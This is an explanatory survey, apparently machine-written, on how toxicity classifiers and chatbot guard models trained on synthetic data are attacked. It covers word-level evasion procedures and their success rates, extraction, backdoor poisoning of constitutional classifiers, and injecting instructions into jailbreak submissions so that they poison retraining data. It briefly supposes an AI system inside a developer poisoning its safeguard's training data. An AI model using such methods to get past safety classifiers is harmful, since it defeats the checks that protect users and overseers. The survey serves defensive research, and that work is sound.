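# The security of toxicity classifiers trained on synthetic data

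## What these classifiers are and how they are attacked

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that scores text for hateful, abusive or otherwise harmful content. Social-media platforms and forums use these models to decide which posts to hide or send to a human moderator. Companies that offer chatbots also use them, usually calling them guard models or safeguards, to screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies. For chatbots, the forbidden content includes instructions for making weapons as well as slurs and threats.

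Earlier toxicity classifiers learned from posts that people had written and labelled. A growing number now learn from synthetic data, which is text that a language model wrote and often labelled too. The change matters for security because people attack these classifiers. In an evasion attack, they try to reword harmful text so that the classifier misses it. In an extraction attack, they try to make a private copy of the classifier. In a backdoor attack, someone with access to the training data could train the classifier to ignore harmful text that contains a secret mark.

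### From text to score to decision

*ToxiCraft* (Hui, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines the task in its standard form. A text is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) x = [x₁, x₂, …], and the classifier must predict a label y, which is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if it is not. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the average error of its predictions on a training set of N pairs (x, y) is small.

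Most classifiers produce a score before they produce a label. The score usually runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that y = 1. The operator picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. Models compute the score in different ways. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a pair of guard models that the company Astroware AI released for anyone to download, generates a verdict as text and uses the probability of that verdict as its confidence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, that computes a new score after every token of the chatbot's answer and cuts the answer off once a score passes the threshold.

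Suppose 10,000 messages arrive in a day and 200 of them are harmful. The figures below are invented, but any real classifier involves a similar trade-off.

| Threshold | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | False positive rate | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 180 | 20 | 490 | 5% | 27% |
| 0.80 | 150 | 50 | 98 | 1% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 110 | 90 | 10 | 0.1% | 92% |

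The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.95, without changing the model, spares 480 harmless messages but lets another 70 harmful ones through. Because harmless messages are so much more common, even a 5% rate produces more wrong flags than correct ones, so operators of large services keep the rate very low. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set their thresholds so that the classifier flags 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. The smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model has a false positive rate of 4.3% and misses 9.5% of harmful prompts, averaged over seven benchmarks. Its false positive rate isn't directly comparable to the other figures, because benchmarks deliberately include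 many harmless prompts that look harmful, which are rare in ordinary traffic.

The meaning of an attack success rate, the share of attacked harmful texts that the classifier lets pass, also depends on the threshold. In the example, a quarter of the harmful messages pass at a threshold of 0.80 without any attack, so an attack with a success rate of 30% would have achieved almost nothing. At 0.50, only a tenth pass without an attack, so the same 30% would be a threefold increase. A success rate therefore means little without the false positive rate and the pass rate for unattacked text.

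### Why developers generate their training data

Labelled examples of harmful text are scarce and expensive because most posts are harmless, so someone has to read a large random sample to find a few examples of any particular kind of abuse. Hui and colleagues add that existing collections lose posts over time. Twitter's rules allowed researchers to share only the identifiers of posts, which can't be used to retrieve a post once a user or the platform deletes it. They estimate that at least 40% of the harmful tweets in such collections are no longer available. New threats make the shortage worse. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) describe a "cold start" problem, in which moderators can't label examples of new slang or coded hate speech fast enough when it appears, while a language model can write or label them in bulk.

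Implicit hate demeans a group without swearwords or slurs, so researchers who search for posts by keyword mostly miss it. Keyword searches also skew the data they do collect. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) cites a dataset in which more than 93% of the posts mentioning Jewish people were toxic. A classifier trained on such data can score well by treating any mention of the group as a sign of toxicity, but it will then flag harmless posts by and about the people it should protect. Developers can instead use a generator to produce equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements about each group.

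Datasets labeled by people also need new labels when the policy changes. Sharma and colleagues instead generate their training examples from a constitution, a written list of what is forbidden and what is allowed. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of a rule that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, a tightly controlled class. To cover a new danger, the developers amend the list and run the generator again.

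Using a generator also spares people from writing toxic text and from reading much of it, though they usually still check a sample. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), a retrospective on twenty years of Arabic language technology, warns that long exposure to hate speech and harassment can damage annotators' mental health.

Commercial language models often refuse to write abusive training examples or tone them down, and Kath and colleagues review studies in which models removed the expressions a classifier needed to learn. Sharma and colleagues get around this by using a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to be useful but not to avoid harmful answers, and then filtering out any remaining refusals. Automatic labels are also biased. According to one comparison in the survey by Kath and colleagues, models such as Flan-T5 labeled too little text as abusive and chat models such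 as GPT-3.5 labeled too much. Each erred in the same direction across datasets and prompts, so adding more data would not average out the errors.

### ToxiGen, an early example

In 2022, Hartvigsen and colleagues released a dataset of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, roughly half toxic and half benign. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 generated all of them, and 98.2% contain no profanity or slur.

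The method relies on the fact that a language model prompted with several sentences of one kind tends to produce another of the same kind. The researchers gathered benign sentences that mention a group neutrally from blogs and news articles, and implicitly hateful ones from hate forums and Reddit. They fed some of these to GPT-3, read the replies, added the best to the set and repeated the process until they had 20 to 50 example sentences per group. This gave 26 sets of prompts, a toxic and a benign one for each of the 13 groups. GPT-3 produced 260,012 statements from these prompts by ordinary sampling.

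The other 14,174 came from a procedure that the researchers call ALICE, which puts an existing toxicity classifier inside the generation loop. At each step the program weighs candidate next words by a combined score:

score(word) = λ_L · log p_LM(word | text so far) + λ_C · log p_CLF(wanted class | text with that word)

The left-hand term is GPT-3's estimate of how well the word fits. The right-hand term is the score from the classifier, a version of HateBERT, which was built to detect abusive language. Hartvigsen and colleagues gave each term a weight of 0.5. With a toxic prompt they set the wanted class to "benign", so the search favours statements that continue a hateful line of thought but that HateBERT classifies as benign. With a benign prompt they set it to "toxic" and got harmless statements that HateBERT was likely to flag. ALICE is in effect an evasion attack that the defender runs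 on a classifier to collect training examples. In a test on 125 prompts, HateBERT misclassified 26.4% of ALICE's statements, against 16.8% of those from ordinary sampling.

Each statement was labelled according to its prompt, so text that GPT-3 wrote after toxic examples was labelled toxic and text it wrote after benign examples was labelled benign. The researchers also asked people to judge statements generated from the same 125 prompts. With ordinary sampling, the human judgement matched the label for 95.2% of the statements labelled benign but only 67.7% of those labelled toxic. With ALICE, the figures were 92.1% and 40.3%. The last figure is low partly because ALICE steers the text generated from toxic prompts towards harmless content. Most of the errors were therefore "toxic" labels on text that readers did not find toxic, which would tend to make a classifier flag too much.

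The rarer error, a "benign" label on text that readers did not find benign, matters more for security because a backdoor is made of such examples. The sample is small (63 benign prompts), but if its rate of nearly 5% held for the whole dataset, the dataset would contain several thousand such statements by accident, and a few dozen planted ones would be hard to find among them. Fine-tuning on ToxiGen still improved existing classifiers on human-written text.

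### A current pipeline, step by step

*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describes how a recent pipeline turns a constitution into a working classifier. The researchers used the pipeline's output in an experiment on backdoors. The classifier must tell dangerous questions about biology from legitimate ones.

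1. The developers write a constitution that specifies the prohibited content.
2. A language model reads it and extracts the individual rules.
3. For each rule the pipeline generates both dangerous and benign queries. It varies the speaker's expertise (a specialist or a layperson), the tone (formal, casual, urgent) and the type of information the query asks for.
4. It generates further benign queries full of technical vocabulary, such as the names of pathogens and laboratory terms, so that the classifier does not learn to treat jargon as a sign of harm.
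5. A selection program removes near-duplicates and favours variety among the rest.
6. The developers fine-tune an existing language model on the labelled queries, which means that they continue its training on this narrower task. Bowers and colleagues used Qwen3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and up to about 33,000 queries.
7. They run the classifier on about 5,000 harmless biology questions, from WildChat and from exam collections among other sources, and set the threshold where it flags 1% of them.

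In the last step, 1% of 5,000 is 50, so the threshold depends on about fifty questions near the top of the harmless range. Bowers and colleagues do not mention a person reading the queries one by one. As in ToxiGen, each label seems to follow from the kind of query the pipeline was meant to produce.

Other developers follow the same plan. The corpus behind *HaloGuard 1.0* has 1,259,451 records, which the company generated from 46 constitution files with 2,940 subcategories. In a single call, the generator writes a harmful prompt and a harmless one that share a subject and vocabulary but differ in intent, such as a prompt about arson and one about the forensic investigation of fires. Harmless prompts close to a forbidden subject make up 47.9% of the corpus, and harmful prompts make up 35.0%. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a pipeline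 that combines 10 invented users with 200 scenarios and two intended verdicts, block or allow. It asks a model for 15 dialogues for each combination, or at most 60,000 in total. The researchers measure the quality of the output by comparing labels with the intended verdicts, a check that ToxiGen's training labels did not get.

According to the HaloGuard report, generated prompts look too clean. They are grammatical, explicit and uniform, so a classifier can learn to recognise the generator's style instead of learning the policy. HaloGuard's developers therefore give the generator a real prompt and have it imitate the length and tone. Sharma and colleagues add variety after generation through paraphrase, translation and known jailbreaking techniques (ways of phrasing a request so that a chatbot's safeguards fail), and mix in harmless text from outside contractors. Synthetic data thus usually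 involves some human text. ToxiGen began with sentences from hate forums, and the HaloGuard generator works from samples of real traffic and public benchmarks.

### What each attacker wants, knows and can touch

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send queries and read the answers. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

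In an evasion attack, the attacker tries to get a particular harmful text past a trained classifier while keeping it harmful. They can change only that text, by rewording it, misspelling it or placing it in a different context. Black-box access is enough if they can see which attempts fail, and white-box access lets them compute which changes lower the score most. Experimenters can easily neglect to check that the altered text is still harmful, but counting rewordings that remove the insult overstates the attack success rate.

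In extraction, also known as model stealing, an attacker copies the classifier by sending it many texts, recording its answers and training another model, called the surrogate, on the pairs. This requires query access and a supply of suitable texts. Each query gives the attacker more information if the service returns scores rather than only "flagged" or "not flagged". The attacker may want to avoid paying for the original or to practise evasion unobserved. Wang and Luan (2026) note in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that successful extraction can help an attacker construct adversarial samples, which for a toxicity classifier are harmful texts that pass. Attackers don't need to extract an open model like HaloGuard because they can download it for free.

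Two measures describe how good a surrogate is. Agreement is the share of test texts that the surrogate and the target label the same way. Transfer is how well an attack prepared on the surrogate works against the target. Agreement is informative only on a test set with a good share of harmful text. In the example above, the target flags 248 of 10,000 messages at a threshold of 0.80, so a surrogate that never flags anything agrees with it 97.5% of the time. Transfer is the measure that matters to someone planning to evade the target.

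A backdoor is a rule, learned from tampered training data, that makes the classifier pass harmful text when it contains a certain trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or some subtler feature of the text. To plant the backdoor, an attacker inserts or alters training examples. These poisoned examples are typically harmful texts that contain the trigger and are labeled "harmless". The attacker later adds the trigger to any harmful text he wants the classifier to pass. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the text at the time of use. They also describe "clean-label" variants, in which the attacker cannot choose the labels.

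The attacker needs to know rather little about the model but must be able to alter its training data. Bowers and colleagues therefore have in mind an employee of the developer, or an AI system working there against its developers' intentions. The attack has to leave the classifier's ordinary behaviour intact, or the developers will notice and not deploy it. Their main check is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the system before real attackers do. Red-teamers who don't know about the trigger have no obvious way to find it. Researchers report how many poisoned examples the attacker needed, how often harmful text with the trigger gets past the classifier, and how much worse the classifier has become at catching harmful text without it.

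### Where each attack enters

The table follows the pipeline from the constitution to the finished service.

| Stage | What an attacker could do there | Attack it serves | Only with synthetic data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution and extracted rules | Remove or narrow a rule, so that the generator writes no examples of some harm | Evasion, through a gap in coverage | Largely |
| Generation prompts | Have the generator put a chosen feature into its texts | Backdoor | Yes |
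| Generator | Tamper with the model so that its output carries the attacker's content | Backdoor | Yes |
| Automatic labels | Bias the labelling model or rule, so that it marks certain harmful texts as harmless | Backdoor | Yes |
| Human text that serves as seed or style sample | Publish text where the developers collect it | Backdoor | No |
| Finished training file | Insert or alter examples | Backdoor | No |
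| Harmless texts for setting the threshold | Add texts that score high, which forces the threshold up | Evasion | No |
| Running classifier, incoming text | Reword the text, or add the trigger | Evasion, or use of a backdoor | No |
| Running classifier, answers | Record answers to many queries | Extraction | No |

The entry in the first row is hedged because human annotators also work from written guidelines, which someone could tamper with. But annotators read real posts and may well object if told to label something vile as acceptable, whereas a generator given no rule about a harm writes no examples of it.

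The generator, its prompts and the automatic labels are new targets for an attacker, and tampering with them can affect more data than a dishonest annotator, who can corrupt only the examples they label. A tampered prompt or labelling rule can affect every example that passes through it, and a tampered generator can affect every dataset made with it, including those of unrelated developers. The poison may not reach the final dataset, because the generator writes new text and a later program discards near-duplicates, which can dilute a trigger or remove it. Researchers measure this with the infection rate, the share of a generator's output that carries the attacker's content.

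Evasion and extraction attacks target the running classifier, so the access they require does not depend on who wrote the training data. Synthetic data could still change how well these attacks work, by making the classifier more or less resistant to rewording or by making its training texts easier for an outsider to imitate. One response to the risk of imitation is to keep the pipeline secret. Sharma and colleagues, for example, say they left out certain details of their method to keep the system secure.

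An insider could also use cruder attacks than poisoning, such as editing the code around the classifier so that it never flags a text containing a certain string. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge this, but they study data poisoning because wrong labels are subtle and developers may have no standard process for reviewing training data. A handful of altered examples might therefore escape the scrutiny that a code change would get.

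## Three views of what synthetic training data does to security

Published work suggests three views of what synthetic data does to a toxicity classifier's security: it makes the classifier safer, it moves the risk and concentrates it in fewer places, or it makes little difference. Few researchers defend any of these views for all three of evasion, extraction and backdoors. Most make a claim about only one attack, often in passing, so the arguments below are reconstructions. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, observed that researchers had treated synthetic data mainly as a way to protect privacy and had largely overlooked its security risks.

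### Synthetic data makes classifiers safer

A dataset built from forum posts can include text that an attacker planted in the hope that a developer would collect it. An outsider can't plant examples this way if a language model writes them from a constitution. Sharma and colleagues did not use their own users' conversations even for the harmless part of their training data.

Developers can use real posts to make synthetic hate speech realistic without training on the posts. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took long posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan board and had GPT-4o describe the kind of person likely to have written each one. They added 200,000 general-purpose character descriptions, picked 2,285 varied ones from the combined pool, and had eight language models write in the voice of each character about 34 identity groups. This produced 791,000 labelled statements,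 from which they drew a balanced training set of 67,000. None of the 4chan posts became training examples. Zhang and colleagues chose this method for realism and variety, but it would also hinder an attacker who planted a trigger in the posts, because GPT-4o would have to include the trigger in its description and another model would then have to reproduce it.

Developers can also generate examples of whatever their data lacks. In HateXplain, a widely used collection of human-written posts, three groups account for 44.4% of the examples that name a target, and the ten rarest groups together account for 2.7%. Classifiers also miss more hate speech about some targets than others. When Zhang and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, it missed 15% of the hate speech about religion and 27% of that about sexuality. Attackers don't need to reword anything if the classifier covers their target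 badly.

A model can also generate variations on known attacks for the classifier to train on. Sharma and colleagues gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques, had it invent new attacks, and trained the classifier on the results. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) generates imitations of attacks that people wrote and judges them by whether training on them helps against later rounds of human attacks. As few as 500 real attacks were enough for an improvement. Generation is also quick. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes Rapid Response, a method Anthropic uses. When a new jailbreak gets past the classifier, a language model writes variants of it and the developers retrain the classifier on them.

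The argument is weakest for extraction, which does not require the training data itself. An attacker may still find it harder to assemble suitable queries when the training texts are generated, because the developer can keep them private, whereas anyone can collect public posts.

### The privacy argument

Synthetic data is also said to protect the privacy of people whose posts would otherwise be in the training set. Someone who queries a model can sometimes learn facts about the records it was trained on. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that synthetic data copies the statistical properties of a real dataset "without retaining any personally identifiable information". *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models* (2023) claims only that it could ease privacy concerns about social-media data.

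In *When Machine Learning Models Leak*, Slokom, de Wolf and Larson (2022) tested whether a model leaks less if its training data is synthetic. Their classifier predicts whether a person in the Netherlands will move house within two years. They trained one version on real records from 2013 and another on synthetic records. A statistical program generated the synthetic records one attribute at a time, basing each attribute on the ones before it. The two versions predicted about equally well.

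The attacker in this experiment knows many facts about a person, including whether they moved, and wants to learn one more, such as their gender. The attacker submits the person's record to the classifier once with each possible value. If the classifier gives the correct prediction for only one value, the attacker guesses that value. Otherwise the attacker guesses from the published frequencies. The table shows how often the first method worked on a sample of 2,904 people from the original training data.

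| Attribute | Correct guesses, real training data | Correct guesses, synthetic training data |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92 of 92 | 35 of 79 |
| Age | 37 of 38 | 7 of 17 |
| Income (five categories) | 37 of 37 | 6 of 27 |

For gender and income, the guesses against the synthetic version were about as good as chance. But the method produced a guess for only about 3% of people at most, so the attacker's overall results barely changed. Slokom and colleagues conclude that the synthetic version leaks as much as the original or slightly less. The overall results understate the benefit to the few people whose details the attacker had guessed correctly almost every time against the original.

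This experiment used tables of personal data, and generated text can leak in a different way. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on film reviews or news articles and had it write a synthetic dataset. They then tried to tell from the synthetic dataset alone whether a given text had been among the originals. Their attack scored 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker with access to the fine-tuned model scored above 0.9. The test favoured the attacker, because Meeus and colleagues had planted the texts in question and repeated each one a dozen times. Even so, eight-word sequences from a planted text almost never reappeared in the synthetic data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) is a guide to generating data under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any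 one record can affect the output. It cites such attacks as a reason to develop audits specifically for generated text.

The strong claim is therefore wrong when the generator has learned from private posts. It is much more plausible when an off-the-shelf model works from a constitution, because the developer puts no users' posts into the pipeline. HaloGuard's generator, which imitates samples of real traffic, falls somewhere in between. The privacy benefit may also be small in this field. *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research* (2024) notes that few applications gain from it, since online-safety data is sensitive for reasons beyond privacy and its holders tightly restrict sharing. Privacy is also separate from the three attacks, since a classifier that reveals nothing about its training data can still miss a reworded insult.

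### Synthetic data moves the risk and concentrates it

The developer's control over every example is less reassuring if the attacker works for the developer. A few employees can produce a synthetic dataset with one generator and one set of prompts, whereas a scraped dataset may be labeled by many annotators. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025), in *Insider Training*, consider employees and misaligned models the most capable attackers because they have direct access to the data. Bowers and colleagues suggest that companies restrict internal access to the classifier's fine-tuning data. This would keep some attackers out, but fewer people would be able to notice tampering.

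When examples are easy to generate, datasets can grow too large for anyone to read in full, which may also make tampering harder to notice. In experiments on language-model pretraining, Anthropic and two British institutes found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents was enough for an attack to succeed, regardless of the amount of training data. If the same holds for classifiers, poisoned examples would make up a smaller share of what a reviewer sees as the dataset grows.

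Outsiders can still poison the training data when developers use outside text as seeds. Huang and colleagues show this with Rapid Response, in which the developer asks a generator for variants of new jailbreaks and trains the classifier on them. Their attacker submits a jailbreak that also contains instructions for the generator. The generator may follow those instructions and write text of the attacker's choosing, which enters the training set with the label "harmful". Each submission became about three training examples, so 18 submissions were enough to poison roughly 1% of a set of 6,000. Although the attacker could not choose the labels, Huang and colleagues made the classifier flag selected kinds of harmless text and, in other runs, planted a backdoor. A developer who generated all the training data from a constitution would avoid this attack but lose the quick response to new jailbreaks.

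Outsiders may also be able to imitate the training data. Sharma and colleagues printed their full constitutions in an appendix. An outsider could in principle give one to a public model, have it generate similar texts, and use them as queries in an extraction attack. It's unclear how closely these texts would resemble the real training data, because many public models refuse requests that a helpful-only generator carries out.

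HaloGuard's developers raised the concern that a classifier learns its generator's style. This could make the classifier easier to evade. *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models* found that simple prompts produce text that lacks variety and differs in style from what people write. A classifier trained on such text might catch insults phrased in the generator's style but miss the same insults in a forum user's words. Two companies that use the same generator could then have classifiers with the same gaps. Zhang and colleagues report that using several generators reduces dependence on any one model's style or safety behaviour.

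### The origin of the data matters little

Training reduces the classifier's average error on labelled texts, and the calculation is the same whoever wrote them. The classifier learns whatever features predict the labels, and an attacker looks for changes that alter those features but keep the meaning. Human-written data also teaches misleading features, such as the mere mention of a minority group. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) successfully attacked established hate-speech detectors, both by rewording texts and by copying the detectors. Several of these detectors had been trained on human-written posts.

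The argument is simplest for extraction, which uses only the classifier's answers. It has some experimental support for backdoors. Huang and colleagues also put their poisoned examples into the training set without passing them through a generator, and the backdoor still worked.

This reasoning has a gap, because the calculation leaves out authorship, which affects which texts are in the dataset and therefore which misleading features the classifier can learn. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, examined this with a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models often answer yes if every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". A special test set contains many pairs on which this and similar shortcuts fail.

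Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model, on six different amounts of human-written data, from zero to 391,722 examples. From these starting points, they continued training with up to 73,080 examples that were either human-written or synthetic. They expected the synthetic examples to improve ordinary accuracy and increase reliance on shortcuts, but that pattern appeared clearly from only one starting point. In most settings, the human-written examples helped more on the special test set, or did less harm, than the synthetic ones. When the researchers chose synthetic examples that fitted the word-overlap shortcut, accuracy on the pairs designed to defeat that shortcut fell towards zero.

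The selection of examples thus mattered much more than whether a person or a model wrote them. However, the generator had been fine-tuned on the same human-written dataset, so its output probably resembled that dataset more closely than text generated from a constitution resembles real posts. The experiment also included no attacker searching for weaknesses.

Earlier evidence on ordinary accuracy points the other way. *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2023) compared training data from GPT-3.5 with real data on ten types of task. The synthetic data generally produced worse classifiers, although including a few real examples in the prompt helped. The paper also suggests that subjective tasks, which surely include toxicity classification, need richer training data. Generators have improved since then. A small model that Zhang and colleagues trained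 on PersonaHate outperformed OpenAI's moderation service on two of four benchmarks, one of which was itself machine-written. None of these results measures resistance to attack, and a classifier can be accurate on ordinary posts but easy to evade.

### What each view predicts

Someone could consistently believe that synthetic data helps against evasion, makes backdoors easier for insiders and has no effect on extraction, so it is best to test the predictions separately for each type of attack.

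| Attack | If synthetic data makes classifiers safer | If it concentrates the risk | If origin matters little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copying takes somewhat more queries, because the attacker lacks texts like the private training data | Copying takes fewer queries when the attacker writes them with the same or a similar generator | The number of queries depends on the classifier and its answers, whoever wrote the training data |
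| Evasion | Fewer rewordings pass, because the developer trained on many variants | Rewordings like the generator's fail, but unfamiliar ones pass, often against several companies' classifiers | Success rates are similar for classifiers of similar accuracy and false positive rate |
| Backdoors | Outsiders rarely succeed, because their text does not reach the training set | An insider, a tampered generator or a few poisoned seeds can affect many examples | About the same number of poisoned examples works in either kind of dataset |

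The dispute over evasion is about whether generators produce the rewordings that attackers use. A fair test would train one copy of a base model on human-written data and another on synthetic data, set both classifiers to the same false positive rate, and attack them in the same way. Comparing a chatbot protected by a classifier with an unprotected one shows only that the classifier helps.

The disagreement about extraction is over how easy it is to copy the classifier. Researchers could train one surrogate on the target's labels for texts from the developer's generator and another on its labels for the same number of ordinary posts, then compare how often each agrees with the target on a common test set. If the generator's texts give no advantage, the case for worrying about shared generators is much weaker for extraction.

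Backdoors raise two disputes. The first is whether poison passes through a generator into the synthetic data. Liang and colleagues found that ordinary poison rarely does, but that an attacker can design poison to spread this way. The second is how likely the defender is to find the poison. A developer who keeps good records can trace each synthetic example to a rule and a prompt, and can spot a text whose label contradicts them. This would reveal changes to the finished file, but not necessarily changes to the prompts. If neither the records nor a review of the data reveals the tampering, the developer has to rely on red-teaming, as with human-written data.

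## How often rewording gets harmful text past a classifier

Published evasion attacks change characters, words or whole sentences. Each kind of change removes features the classifier learned to associate with harm but preserves the meaning for a reader.

### How a change in wording lowers the score

Misspelling an insult changes how the tokenizer splits it. Instead of the token that the classifier learned to associate with abuse, the word becomes fragments that also occur in harmless words. This lowers the toxicity score, but people can still easily read the insult.

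Word-level attacks can replace a word that appeared in thousands of training posts labelled hateful with a synonym that appeared in only a handful. The swap removes the evidence that the classifier relied on, while the text can still mean the same to a reader.

In a sentence-level attack, a language model rewrites the whole text. It changes the vocabulary, word order and tone together, so few of the original patterns remain. This type of attack is also the most likely to change the meaning, because the model may soften the abuse or leave it out.

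Character and word attacks need a way to decide where to make changes. Most of them delete or mask each word in turn, query the classifier again, and rank the words by how far the score drops:

importance(wᵢ) = score(x) − score(x without wᵢ)

Suppose a 60-word text scores 0.90 and the threshold is 0.50 (the figures are invented). The program uses 60 queries to test the effect of deleting each word. Deleting one word lowers the score to 0.62, deleting another lowers it to 0.75, and deleting any of the others barely changes it. The program tries several replacements for the first word and keeps the one that lowers the score to 0.66. It then does the same with the second word, which lowers the score to 0.48. The text now passes with two words changed, after perhaps 80 queries.

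This procedure requires the attacker to see the classifier's score. If a service returns only "flagged" or "not flagged", deleting a single word will rarely change the result, so the attacker learns little about which words matter. Paraphrasing works without scores because the attacker can keep trying new versions until one passes.

### Early attacks

For years, researchers tested attacks on Perspective, a free Google service that scores comments for toxicity. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) made small changes, such as misspelling the abusive words, to the sample phrases on the service's demonstration website. These changes consistently lowered the scores of highly toxic phrases to the level of harmless ones.

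*Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed a program that corrects misspellings before Perspective scores the text, and reported that this brought the scores back up. The paper argued that misspellings combine in too many ways for training examples to cover them. Correcting spelling can't help when an attacker uses a correctly spelt synonym. According to *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), Perspective had not improved significantly since the 2017 attack.

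These experiments will soon be impossible to repeat, because Perspective API's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for research that used the service for measurement.

In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues at Amazon (2024) presented ToxicTrap, a family of automated attacks that combine synonyms with misspellings. They ran it on three classifiers, two trained on online comments and one on tweets, and attacked only toxic texts that the classifier had caught. The version they recommend succeeded on about 99% of the comments and 72% of the tweets, with fewer than 50 queries per text. Retraining the tweet classifier on attacked examples made it much harder to fool.

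When the program could use only synonyms, its success rate rose from 34% of the tweets with five candidates for each word to 67% with twenty. More candidates give the search more ways to lower the score, but they also include worse synonyms.

Bespalov and colleagues relied on automatic limits to preserve the meaning. Each replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original, and a sentence-similarity program had to rate the new text close to the old. These limits let mistakes through. In one variant, a language model suggested the replacements, and the researchers note that it did not produce toxic phrases for two of their sample tweets. The classifier was right to pass those altered tweets, but an automatic count would record them as successful attacks.

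### Five attacks on three detectors

Shen and colleagues had people check whether the reworded texts were still hateful. For their HateBench study, they first had six language models write about 34 identity groups, and three of the researchers labelled the texts by hand. This gave 7,838 texts, of which 3,641 were hateful. They drew 120 of the hateful texts that all three target detectors had flagged.

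The researchers simulated attacks on three detectors: Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation service for developers, and TweetHate, an openly available model for tweets. They used Perspective's score for attacks on identity and Moderation's score for hate, because both matched their definition of hate speech. The simulated attacker knew nothing about how the detectors worked but could see their scores.

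The table gives the attack success rates and the average number of queries for each text. The range covers the three detectors.

| Attack | What it changes | Perspective | Moderation | TweetHate | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 0.782 | 0.728 | 0.758 | 82–126 |
| TextBugger | Characters and words | 0.849 | 0.833 | 0.783 | 131–194 |
| PWWS | Words | 0.933 | 0.903 | 0.883 | 456–504 |
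| TextFooler | Words | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.975 | 207–329 |
| Paraphrase | Whole text | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.833 | 11–19 |

TextFooler was the most successful attack on every detector, and it changed only 11% to 12% of the words. PWWS needed more queries because its ranking also depends on how effective the best replacement for each word would be, but it did not succeed more often. Bespalov and colleagues had earlier found that, on comments, a similar ranking took about eight times as many queries as their simpler one to reach the same success rate.

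For the paraphrase attack, a small open language model called BLOOMZ-3B rewrote the texts. It needed very few queries because it skips the ranking.

All 120 texts had been flagged before the attacks, so the rates do not include hateful texts that pass without an attack. In a comparison on the full set of 7,838 texts, Perspective missed 13% of the hateful ones. Its published accuracy and precision imply that it also wrongly flagged about 22% of the harmless texts. Many of those were difficult cases with swearwords, but few platforms could accept so many wrong flags. If the attacks used a similar threshold, a platform with a higher one would be easier to attack.

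### Correcting for lost meaning

The researchers sampled 30 of the texts and examined the versions each attack produced. Three annotators judged whether each version still targeted the same identity group and whether it was still hateful. Only versions that met both conditions counted as equally hateful.

Against Perspective, the paraphrase attack had a success rate of 0.824, but only 34.8% of the paraphrases that the annotators checked were equally hateful. Multiplying the two gives the share of texts that got past the detector with their hatefulness intact:

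0.824 × 0.348 ≈ 0.29

For TextFooler, the calculation is 0.966 × 0.733 ≈ 0.71. The raw success rates differ by 0.14, and the corrected ones by 0.42.

The corrected rates are approximate because each is the product of two rates measured on different samples. The success rates come from about 120 texts and the human judgements from at most 30. For paraphrase, the 34.8% is probably 8 texts out of 23, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 55% and a corrected rate between 0.16 and 0.45. For TextFooler, 22 texts out of 30 would give a corrected rate between 0.54 and 0.83. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the two attacks on Perspective is unlikely to be due to chance.

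The table below shows the results of the same calculation for every attack. The last row is for a version of TextFooler that is not allowed to change words referring to identity groups.

| Attack | Perspective | Moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.782 × 76.0% = 0.59 | 0.728 × 87.5% = 0.64 | 0.758 × 81.0% = 0.61 |
| TextBugger | 0.849 × 84.6% = 0.72 | 0.833 × 88.5% = 0.74 | 0.783 × 100% = 0.78 |
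| PWWS | 0.933 × 71.4% = 0.67 | 0.903 × 83.3% = 0.75 | 0.883 × 76.9% = 0.68 |
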